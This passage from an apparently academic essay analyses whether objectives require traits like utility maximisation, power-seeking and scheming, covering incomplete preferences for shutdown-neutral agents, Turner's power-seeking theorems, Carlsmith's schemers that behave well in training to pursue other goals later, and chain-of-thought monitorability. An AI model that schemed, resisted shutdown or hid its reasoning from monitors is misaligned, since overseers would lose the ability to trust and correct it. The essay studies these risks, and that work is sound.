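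People who use the argument often add that an agent that maximises expected utility is likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

The first premise is a necessity claim. The objective is to avoid dominated strategies, the policy class is all agents with preferences, and the trait is having preferences that some utility function represents.

Supporters of the premise usually cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

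- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after we mix both with the same chance of a third option.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

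Thornley points out that this theorem has nothing to do with dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which supporters also cite, does concern them, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Other arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities can be led into a sure loss, but these constrain only its beliefs. To support the premise, we need a separate argument that violating each axiom leads to dominated strategies.

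In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave money-pump arguments for all four axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that he argues for completeness first and then uses it to argue for the others. A counterexample to completeness would therefore undermine all four arguments.

### An agent that cannot compare some options

Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them, and may still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If the person were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make them prefer that pot.

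No utility function represents these preferences. The album would need the same utility as the egg, and also the same utility as the egg plus a dollar. But the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, so those two can't have equal utility.

To tell a gap from indifference, we have to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice. Making someone choose once can't reveal a gap, because they have to pick something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that the preference data used to align AI systems generally have this problem, since people can't report that two options are incomparable.

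The money pump for completeness starts with an agent that owns the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album for both, then offers the egg alone for the album. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it may accept both. It would then have the egg but not the dollar, although it could have kept both.

Thornley avoids this outcome by adding a rule that the agent never chooses an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so the rule doesn't make it act against its preferences.

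To see that this holds in general, suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. Then C is also worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both options were worse than A and taken A, so it would never face this choice.

The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Under these assumptions, the agent avoids every money pump for completeness even though no utility function represents its preferences. The agent is therefore a counterexample to the first premise.

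### Petersen's formal version

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns Thornley's rule into a theorem about whole plans. At each choice, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences. It then picks any acceptable plan that wasn't strictly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. Petersen calls this rule Dynamic Strong Maximality.

An agent is exploitable if its own preferences can force it into a sure loss. The agent with the egg is not exploitable, because it was free to refuse either trade. Without Thornley's rule, however, it might still have made both trades and lost a dollar. Petersen therefore proves a stronger theorem, that an agent following the new rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

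This holds when the agent knows what each choice will lead to, whether it reconsiders its plan at every step, reasons backwards from its final choices or sticks to its original plan. It also holds under uncertainty, although for an agent that reconsiders at every step we must also assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Instead of full transitivity, Petersen needs only the weaker condition that no cycle of "at least as good as" includes a strict preference.

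The exact rule matters because a similar one, which ignores how plans compared earlier, can still leave an agent that reasons backwards with a dominated outcome, as Petersen shows.

### Replies to the counterexample

In the discussion of Thornley's article, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that some coherence theorems do exist, and proved one. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two states of the world, and no cycle of switches costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, then it must demand payment to return to the first, because otherwise the three switches would form a money pump.

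The proof is correct, but an agent with a price for every switch can already compare any two states. The theorem therefore shows that avoiding money pumps constrains agents with complete preferences, but it doesn't show whether preferences have to be complete. Shah and Thornley largely agree on this, and disagree mainly about whether earlier authors made a serious mistake.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with preferential gaps could do better by its own standards. They imagine two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy most and the other likes it least. The pair will therefore refuse to switch from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni.

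Suppose that over 100 evenings they would have mushroom 40 times, anchovy 30 and pepperoni 30. They could agree to allow some of the vetoed switches at random, so that on average 10 evenings move from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. They would then have mushroom 30 times, anchovy 30 and pepperoni 40, which both would prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps have an incentive to complete their preferences.

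*Why Not Subagents?* presents its argument as a sketch and lists several weaknesses. For example, the two subagents plan ahead when making their agreement but not when trading. The argument also assumes that an agent always refuses to switch between options it can't compare, but an agent using Thornley's approach may accept such a switch. If it has mushroom and knows it can trade that for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it can rule out any plan that ends with mushroom and still be free to choose anchovy. Thornley accepts in the discussion that this requires the agent to look ahead, so the argument is more convincing for short-sighted agents.

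Wentworth also objects that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that one choice doesn't show how the agent would choose if it faced the same options again. An agent offered the egg, the egg plus a dollar, or the album might take the album today and the egg plus a dollar tomorrow, but it would never take the egg alone.

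This disagreement is about whether the trait is absent. When outcomes are certain, any single undominated choice fits some complete ranking, because we can put whatever the agent chose at the top. Thornley's agent therefore has the trait if it means only that the agent's choices on one occasion fit a utility function. But the first premise of the original argument requires a stronger trait, that one utility function represents the agent's preferences between all outcomes, and the agent lacks this.

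For safety, how the agent behaves after picking a plan may matter more. Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design agents that don't try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. Wentworth worries that such an agent could settle on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then protect that plan. Petersen answers that Thornley's design includes further conditions to prevent this, but Petersen has not yet worked out how the full design would behave. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, but that alone doesn't make it safe to shut down.

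Some researchers now treat expected-utility maximisation as an assumption that needs defending. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes it when studying power-seeking, but doubts that the threat of sure losses justifies the assumption.

### Lookup tables

For internal traits, a lookup table works as a counterexample for almost any objective that scores only behaviour. The table records what a policy with the best reward does in each of a finite set of situations, or the probability of each action if the policy chooses at random. A second program looks up the current situation and follows the table. It behaves identically to the original policy, so it earns the same reward.

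In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used this idea to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length and store them all in a machine. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and returns the next line. It could hold a sensible conversation on any subject, but Block argued that all the intelligence it showed would be the programmers'.

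An objective that scores only behaviour in finitely many situations can't require a system to search, represent goals or understand anything, as long as the policy class includes every possible lookup table. Someone may have used a search program to fill in the table, but the finished system doesn't search when it runs. The table doesn't refute the separate claim that someone has to search at some point.

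Like the robot that looked up which button to press, such a table can still contain a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, but it doesn't use the model to plan.

### When every policy maximises something

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) shows that we can describe any behaviour as maximising a utility function. If we know what an agent would do after every possible history, we can define a utility function that gives 1 point each time an agent takes that action and 0 points otherwise. Over 100 steps, the original agent earns 100 points, and an agent that acts differently at any step earns fewer.

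If "goal-directed" means only "maximises some utility function", then every policy is goal-directed. That includes the policies of a robot that only twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with A, though neither seems to have a goal in the ordinary sense. Every objective would trivially require the trait, and we could predict nothing about what a system will do from knowing that it had the trait.

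Shah and Thornley count different things as outcomes, which is why Shah can find a utility function for any behaviour even though no utility function represents Thornley's agent. Thornley's outcomes are things the agent might end up with, such as the egg or the album. Shah's are complete histories that include the agent's own actions, so the utility function can reward the agent for whatever it did.

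*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) uses Shah's idea to construct a more useful agent. It starts with a trading program whose only objective is profit, then describes a second program that gets 1 point each time it does what the first would have done. The second program earns the same profit, but it also makes the same illegal trades. It would therefore fail the last of our four steps as a counterexample to the claim that maximum profit requires illegal trading.

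The article also describes a version that copies only legal actions and makes no trade when the original would break the law. This version does lack the trait, but we can no longer assume it earns the same reward. If the original earns £100 a day and £10 of that comes from illegal trades, the law-abiding copy earns £90. It would match the original only if the objective penalised lawbreaking enough, or if legal trades could make up the £10.

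"Goal-directed" needs a narrower definition to be informative. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes goal-directed behavior as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. If those outcomes are states of the world, such as a parcel reaching its address, the twitching robot no longer counts as goal-directed.

Some objectives do require goal-directed behaviour in this narrower sense. Suppose the courier's addresses are across a river with two bridges, and either may be closed on a given day. A courier who always heads for the same bridge will miss deliveries, so every optimal policy has to switch bridges when one is closed. A table that lists an open bridge for each day would do this too. The objective therefore requires the courier to adapt to deliver the parcels, but it doesn't require the courier to represent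 that goal internally.

Grace argues, against Shah, that coherence arguments still give us reason to expect advanced AI to become goal-directed. Shah also thinks people may well build goal-directed systems, but bases this on what people want from AI rather than on the coherence theorems. Both claims are about which systems are likely, so a constructed counterexample can't refute them.

### Policies too large to exist

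A complete lookup table is often physically impossible. If each word of a conversation had only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10^100 possible conversations of 100 words, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

The table still refutes a claim about all possible policies, but not a claim about systems that we could build, because we couldn't build the table. A real chatbot that handles all those conversations must produce most of its replies in some other way. This doesn't prove that it must search or have goals, since there may be other compact methods. Limits on size can make some internal traits necessary, but we have to prove this separately for each trait.

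The objection has little force against the other two constructions. The help desk needs only a database of past orders, and Thornley's agent needs only to look ahead and remember the options it has turned down.

### Policies that training never finds

A trait-free policy may be small enough to build even if training is unlikely to find it. For example, the network that evolved on Picbreeder draws the skull without the trained network's internal structure. This shows that the task doesn't require that structure, even if gradient descent would never have found the evolved network.

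A counterexample that training can't reach still disproves the claim that the objective requires the trait. It may still be true that the training method almost always produces the trait, and that may be what a developer needs to know, but evidence for it has to come from the training method as well as the objective.

The law-abiding trading program shows why a training method might miss a good policy. Its designers can measure profit every day, but may wait much longer for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. The article suggests first training a program for profit, then training another to imitate only its acceptable actions, which could roughly double the cost of training. A developer willing to pay more or use a different method may therefore still be able to obtain a policy that ordinary training rarely finds.

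### Policies that match only on the situations tested

If a trait-free policy matches the best reward only in the situations we tested, we haven't proved that the objective doesn't require the trait. Suppose half of all requests are ambiguous, and 5 per cent of those come from new customers with no history. The help desk that never asks can only guess what these customers mean, so it earns 0.5 on average where asking would earn 0.8. Its average loss across all requests is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0075. An objective that covers new customers therefore requires asking them what they mean, although it doesn't require asking customers whose history makes that clear.

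A lookup table has the same weakness if it covers only the test questions. It can get a perfect score on the test but has no answer to a new question. It shows that passing the test doesn't require understanding, but it doesn't show whether answering new questions does.

Petersen's theorem is less vulnerable to this objection because it covers every decision problem of the stated kind, rather than a sample. But an agent may discover new options after acting and then regret an earlier choice. This can happen to agents with complete preferences too. Petersen extends the rule so that the agent also considers better options it could have had earlier. The agent may then have to choose a particular one of two options it can't compare, but some of its preferential gaps always remain.

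## What "most optimal policies" can mean

A constructed counterexample doesn't tell us whether policies without the trait are common. Many arguments about AI claim only that "most" have the trait, which can mean three different things:

- Most reward functions make the trait optimal.
- Most optimal policies for one reward function have the trait.
- Most networks that training could find have the trait.

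Any of these can be true while the others are false.

### Most reward functions

The power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues is a claim about reward functions. To see how it works, suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a cellar. The right door leads to a hall, from which the robot can go on to the kitchen or the garden. Every door locks behind it, and the robot earns a reward only for the place where it ends up. If the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1, we can assign them in six ways:

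| Cellar | Kitchen | Garden | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

The right door is best in four of the six cases, or two thirds. The fraction is the same if we draw the rewards independently from any single continuous distribution, because each place is then equally likely to have the highest reward.

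We can also reach this result without listing the cases. If an assignment makes the left door best, swapping the cellar's reward with the kitchen's makes the right door best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so the right door is best in at least as many assignments as the left. Swapping the cellar's reward with the garden's instead produces another set in which the right door is best, so the right door is best in at least twice as many.

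The general theorem applies this argument to everything an agent can do after each action. It describes each possible future by how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, once we swap the names of some states. If the agent can't reach either group of states in any other way, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second.

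A related theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, and it compares only the final states they can reach. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of other final states within reach. If the highest reward were equally likely to be in any of 1,000 final states, dying immediately would be optimal 0.1 per cent of the time. That figure is an average over every way of assigning the rewards, most of which look nothing like Pac-Man's real score.

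Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could go on to earn from it, averaged over a range of reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and only the long run matters, the hall has a power of 0.67 and the cellar 0.5.

But the action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, going north keeps three final states available, while going north-east keeps only two of those three. North leads to more power (0.75 against 0.67), but it is a longer route to the two shared states, so it is optimal only when the third state is best, which happens a third of the time.

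### One fixed objective

Now suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for ending up in the cellar and nothing elsewhere. Every optimal policy goes left. The theorem still holds, because moving the reward to the kitchen or the garden would make the right door best. But this robot's objective rewards the cellar, so those two alternative objectives don't affect what it should do.

Turner and colleagues say that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions over them. This means we can take any single reward function and count its rearrangements, but the function we started with may not be in the majority.

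Counting the optimal policies for one reward function can give the opposite answer from counting reward functions. Suppose the cellar and the kitchen each earn 1 and the garden earns 0. A policy has to specify what the robot would do in the hall, even if it never goes there. Ignoring policies that choose at random, there are three optimal ones:

- go left, and choose the kitchen if ever in the hall
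- go left, and choose the garden if ever in the hall
- go right, and choose the kitchen.

Two thirds of these go left. If we count only what the robot does, one of the two optimal routes goes left. The objective is the same in both counts, so someone who says that "most optimal policies" go left has to explain why unused instructions should count.

### Three grades of instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying alive, gathering information or acquiring money. Tarsney asks how far this idea applies to power when we know almost nothing about an agent's goals.

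Tarsney imagines an agent that maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, leave every pattern of utilities possible, and almost never make the agent indifferent between all outcomes. The agent breaks ties at random. If one position gives the agent more power than another, the pull towards it can have three grades:

- Weak convergence: the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other.
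- Strict convergence: the agent is more likely to choose it.
- Absolute convergence: the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Each must hold for every draw that meets the conditions.

The grade depends on what we mean by more power. Tarsney compares positions by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability:

| What the more powerful position offers | Strongest grade that always holds |
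|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, and room to go further in every direction | Absolute |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, and room to go further in every direction | Strict |

For example, a voucher for tea, coffee or juice offers everything that a voucher for tea or coffee does. If each drink is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent strictly prefers the larger voucher a third of the time and is indifferent otherwise. If it breaks ties at random, it takes the larger voucher two thirds of the time, which is strict but not absolute convergence.

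An agent that can raise the probability of any outcome to 90 per cent, rather than 50, can make whichever outcome it prefers more likely. It will want that ability unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

Most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others, and Tarsney proves that they can't all be ranked by power. Suppose a lottery will send a traveller to one of four resorts. The traveller can either veto one resort, leaving the others with a 1 in 3 chance each, or raise one resort's chance to 1 in 2, leaving the others with 1 in 6 each.

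If three resorts are worth 1 to the traveller and one is worth 0, the veto is worth 1 and the boost 0.83. If one resort is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0, the veto is worth 0.33 and the boost 0.5. An easily pleased traveller therefore prefers the veto, and a fussy one prefers the boost. We can't say which choice is more likely without knowing which kind of traveller is more common, and we can't learn that from a general definition of power.

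Tarsney makes an important exception for positions from which an agent could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. The agent would have more power there than in almost any other position, so most goals would favour reaching such a position unless doing so required great sacrifice or risk. The theorems are therefore more informative about an AI system with a good chance of near-total control than about one among many competitors.

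### What arguments about risk need

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than the theorems provide. That case must show that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. But an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too.

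Turner and colleagues' theorems are mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad points out that an agent could want both in order to help people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it.

Thorstad also shows that the count is easy to reverse. Suppose entering the cellar switches the robot off, and we replace the cellar with a network of 98 harmless rooms where the robot can settle. There are now 98 final places behind the left door and two behind the right, so 98 per cent of reward assignments with a single best place favour the left door. By this reasoning, designers could make shutdown attractive by adding rooms. We could object that a sensible robot would value all 98 rooms alike, but then we can no longer treat every rearrangement of rewards as equally relevant.

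Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could hardly have ended up with these numbers swapped, so counting the swapped version is little help in predicting what they will do. Similarly, we can't use the theorem to predict that trained agents will resist shutdown unless we also have evidence that training could easily have given them goals that favour resisting it. The objection doesn't show that training will produce safe goals.

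Turner now accepts that optimal policies are a misleading guide to trained systems, and regards the thousands of hours spent on power-seeking theorems as misdirected. One reason is that in modern training, reward mainly controls how strongly each example changes the network. A network trained this way does not necessarily try to obtain reward.

Turner still thinks the permutation argument is useful, but as an argument about decision procedures that we can redirect by changing their goal. The procedure doesn't have to be optimal. If the robot picks at random among places worth at least 2, it ends up in the kitchen or garden two thirds of the time across the six assignments. A robot that seeks the lowest reward also goes right in four of the six. But if the robot imitates a person who always goes left, changing the rewards has no effect, and the argument doesn't apply. So we have to know how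 a system chooses before we can say what most goals would lead it to do.

### Counting trained networks

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses a similar argument about the networks that training could find. A schemer is an AI system that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. In this sense, more high-reward systems are schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

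Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a high-reward model to be a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function picked at random from those that fit the examples would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right on each new pair. Almost every such function therefore fails on new pairs, but the trained network could add them correctly.

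Networks can represent the bad functions, so this needs another explanation. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks had nearly perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53 per cent on test data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent on the same test, even though the bad networks often had similar parameters.

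Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat all possibilities as equally likely just because we don't know which is favoured. They also doubt that an AI system's goals are distinct things that we can count. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and its behaviour in its usual surroundings doesn't determine whether its goal is to catch flies or to catch small black dots. If there is no further fact about which goal the frog has, counting these as two goals is arbitrary.

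Their criticism undermines the inference from a large number of possible schemers to a high probability of scheming. It doesn't establish their own estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. That estimate rests partly on brief claims about what networks learn easily, such as functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change.

### Choosing a measure

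*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies Bertrand's paradox, which shows how much the choice of measure matters. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we say how we choose the chord. If we choose its two ends at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle, the probability is 1/4.

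In the discussion of that article, one commenter argued that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of possibilities. The author answered that this is another counting argument, and that selection can still favor outcomes that make up a small share of the possibilities. Very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution has produced many clever animals with legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the less the count resembles how developers train the system.

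For neural networks, a more promising measure is volume in parameter space. A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, so each network is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The volume of a behaviour is the share of this space where networks show it, often weighted by how likely the random starting parameters are to fall there. This differs from counting functions because many parameter settings can produce the same function.

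Suppose a tiny network has ten switches, each on or off. One rule fits the training data and generalises well, and it needs only three switches in exact positions. The other seven can be in any position, so 128 settings of the network carry out this rule. Another 100 rules fit the data but generalise badly, and each needs all ten switches in exact positions. So 99 per cent of the rules that fit the data generalise badly, even though 56 per cent of the settings that fit it (128 out of 228) generalise well.

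Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied to Belrose and Pope that counting parameter settings correctly predicts that networks generalise, because simple functions leave more parameters free. On this view, the argument about addition fails because it counts functions, and a counting argument about schemers could still succeed if it counts parameter settings.

Nobody has done that second count for a realistic network. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's article suggested that schemers might also leave many parameters free, because a schemer could adopt whatever goal the random starting numbers happened to contain. But a schemer also has to track what is true, what it wants and how to appear well behaved, which could favour honest systems if the network can do only a limited amount of computation. Hubinger and Turner agree that we don't understand parameter space well enough to calculate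 the answer.

There is some evidence that volume roughly predicts how often training finds a given function. This relationship also fits the explanation in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* that networks prefer simple cues because more parameter settings correspond to them. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks usually generalise at least as well as narrower ones. This is hard to explain by counting functions, since a wider network can represent more functions that generalise badly.

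But volume alone doesn't determine where training ends up. Gatmiry and colleagues could make all or none of their sorting networks depend on the second attention layer by slightly changing the scale of the starting weights. The possible networks and their scores were the same in both cases, so volume can't explain the difference. The skull pictures from Picbreeder show that the search method matters too.

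Changing the training data can also change which behaviour training produces. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's article cites a video game experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a program learned to run to the right because the coin it had to collect was always on the right. Moving the coin in about 2 per cent of training episodes was enough to make the program seek the coin. Many strange policies would also have fitted those episodes, but training didn't produce them. The program was far too simple to scheme, so this is evidence about ordinary generalisation rather than about schemers.

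### What a count can support

If training selects networks roughly in proportion to some measure, and 90 per cent of good networks, weighted by that measure, have a trait, we should expect the trait in about nine training runs out of ten. We can test this prediction by training repeatedly, and correct the measure if the prediction fails. A developer planning for the next system may find such a prediction more useful than a proof about all possible policies.

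It still isn't evidence that the objective requires the trait, because the other 10 per cent of networks perform well without it. Even a probability of 1 wouldn't be enough. When the help desk's penalty for a question is 0.5, every rate of asking about ambiguous requests is optimal. If we pick a rate at random between 0 and 1, the chance of picking exactly 0 is zero, so with probability 1 the policy sometimes asks. But the policy that never asks is also optimal, so the objective doesn't require asking.

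## Necessity under limited capacity, compute and training

A policy without the trait may earn the best possible reward but be unusable in practice, because it needs more memory than the system has or because training can't find it. For a claim about real systems, we need to calculate the necessity gap using only policies that those systems can learn and run.

Relaxing a limit adds policies to the class. Adding only policies that lack the trait can shrink the gap but not widen it, and adding only policies that have it can do the reverse. Relaxing a limit usually adds both kinds, so we can't assume that a larger system needs a trait less than a smaller one.

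### A help desk with limited storage

The help desk could avoid asking questions if it had every customer's order history. Suppose it has room for the histories of only a fraction m of its customers, who all write equally often, and each question still subtracts 0.2. On an ambiguous request from a stored customer, the program earns 1 without asking. With any other customer, asking earns 0.8 and guessing earns 0.5 on average. Half of all requests are ambiguous, so the best policy earns

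0.5 + 0.5 × [m + 0.8(1 − m)] = 0.9 + 0.1m,

and the best policy that never asks earns

0.5 + 0.5 × [m + 0.5(1 − m)] = 0.75 + 0.25m.

The gap for asking is the difference, 0.15(1 − m).

| Share of customers stored | Best reward | Best reward without asking | Necessity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 50 per cent | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.075 |
| 80 per cent | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0 |

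If the program stores fewer than 80 per cent of its customers, every policy that is near-optimal with a tolerance of 0.03 has to ask. If it stores 80 per cent or more, a policy that never asks is good enough. The reward and the customers are the same in both cases.

If some customers write more often than others, m should be the share of requests that come from customers whose histories the program stores. If a fifth of the customers send 80 per cent of the requests, a program that stores only their histories does not need to ask.

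A limit can also make a trait necessary when a larger program wouldn't need it. Suppose the program can store the histories of only a tenth of its customers, and each customer writes several times in one week and then not again for months. If the program never changes which histories it stores, it covers about 10 per cent of requests and can earn at most 0.91. If it keeps replacing old histories with those of recent customers, it might cover 90 per cent and earn 0.99. The gap for updating the store is 0.08, but it would be zero if the program had room for every history.

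### Small agents that have to keep adapting

Many learning programs converge, meaning they settle on one solution and stop changing. Others track, meaning they keep adjusting to their current circumstances. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that tracking can beat any converging algorithm even on a problem whose rules never change.

*Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes a simple problem of this kind. An agent wanders at random among twenty places, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. Now and then it has to predict the colour around it and then look. It can't tell which place it is in, and its memory holds a single number, w. Its predicted probability of black is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w)). After each look, it changes w by a fixed step size times its error.

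With w = 0, the agent predicts black with probability 0.5. If the step size is 4 and the agent sees black, w rises to 2 and the prediction to 0.88. Seeing black again raises the prediction to 0.92. If the agent then sees white, the prediction drops to 0.23.

An agent that settles on one value of w does best by always predicting 0.5, which gives an average logarithmic loss of 0.69. With a well-chosen step size, the tracking agent's loss was 0.10 when it looked on 80 per cent of its steps, and 0.45 when it looked on 20 per cent. With very large step sizes, the tracking agent did worse than the settled agent.

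We can prove that agents with this one-number memory must adapt to do well. While w stays the same, so does the prediction, and no constant prediction has an average loss below 0.69. Any agent that does better in the long run must therefore keep changing w. But an agent that could see which of the twenty places it was in could memorise their colours and would then not need to learn anything more.

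Koop also compared two programs that played Go on a five-by-five board. Both evaluated a position by adding up weights for small patterns of stones, which can't distinguish every position. The converging program learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself and then kept them fixed. The tracking program started each game with random weights and trained on 10,000 simulated games from the current position before every move. The tracking program won 62.5 per cent of games when the patterns covered single points and 86.5 per cent when they covered up to three by three points. It also used less than half as much computing time.

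If limited memory were the only reason for the tracking program's success, its advantage should have shrunk as the patterns became more detailed. Koop suggests that the simplest patterns may have been too crude even for the tracking program to find the best moves. The experiment also compares only two programs, so it doesn't show that every good Go program of that size must track. On a larger board, a program with both fixed and changing weights won 32 per cent of its games against the program GnuGo. It won 18 per cent with changing weights alone and 5 per cent with fixed weights alone.

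*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a class of problems in which the best agents never stop learning. The definition starts with a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis, such as every policy that a network of a given size can compute. Any agent can be described as switching between these behaviours as it gains experience. An agent stops learning if it reaches a point after which it always acts like one member of the basis. A problem is continual if none of the best agents under consideration ever stops learning, so the objective requires learning that never ends.

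In one example, an agent moves around a grid with ten possible arrangements of walls and rewards. At every step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the arrangement changes, and the agent isn't told which one is in force. Each arrangement has a different best policy, so no fixed policy in the basis stays best. A program that kept learning at a constant rate earned more reward than one whose learning rate shrank to zero.

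Abel and colleagues also prove that a problem can be continual relative to one basis and not relative to another. For example, Koop's tracking agent never stops learning if the basis contains only constant predictions, but if the basis also contains the rule "after each look, change w by four times the error", the same agent just follows one fixed rule. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed systems should keep learning, notes that whether a problem counts as continual can also depend on the learning rule. Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because developers can build only networks of a certain size and train them only in certain ways. We still have to say which parts of an agent count as fixed before we can say that it must keep learning.

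### Why long reasoning in a transformer passes through text

A system can also be limited in how much it can compute at each step. A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes information up through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use results only from the layers below. Results from the top layers can return to the bottom layers only as written text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* concludes that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps has to pass through the text.

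Suppose a puzzle takes 100 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and a single pass through a model's layers can do at most 20. The model needs at least five passes, so it has to write something down after each of the first four. It could do a 15-step puzzle in one pass, even if it usually writes out its working.

Whether a transformer has to write out intermediate results depends on the smallest number of steps that must happen one after another. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds. A transformer can do many additions at once, so a long calculation requires writing only if it has no such shortcut.

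Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a measure called opaque serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path. To find the opaque serial depth, they take the shallowest circuit that computes the same result and measure the longest path that doesn't pass through anything people can read, such as a written token. They limit the circuit's size because otherwise a giant lookup table could replace a long computation.

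For example, a unit in a small network might multiply four inputs by weights, add the products and apply an activation function. The multiplications happen in parallel and add 1 to the depth, the sum adds 2 and the activation function adds 1, so the unit adds 4 in total.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that does the model's computation gives an upper bound. In March 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published bounds for Gemma 3, a family of openly available models from Google:

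| Model | Parameters | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | about 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | about 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | about 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 27 billion | 11,662 |

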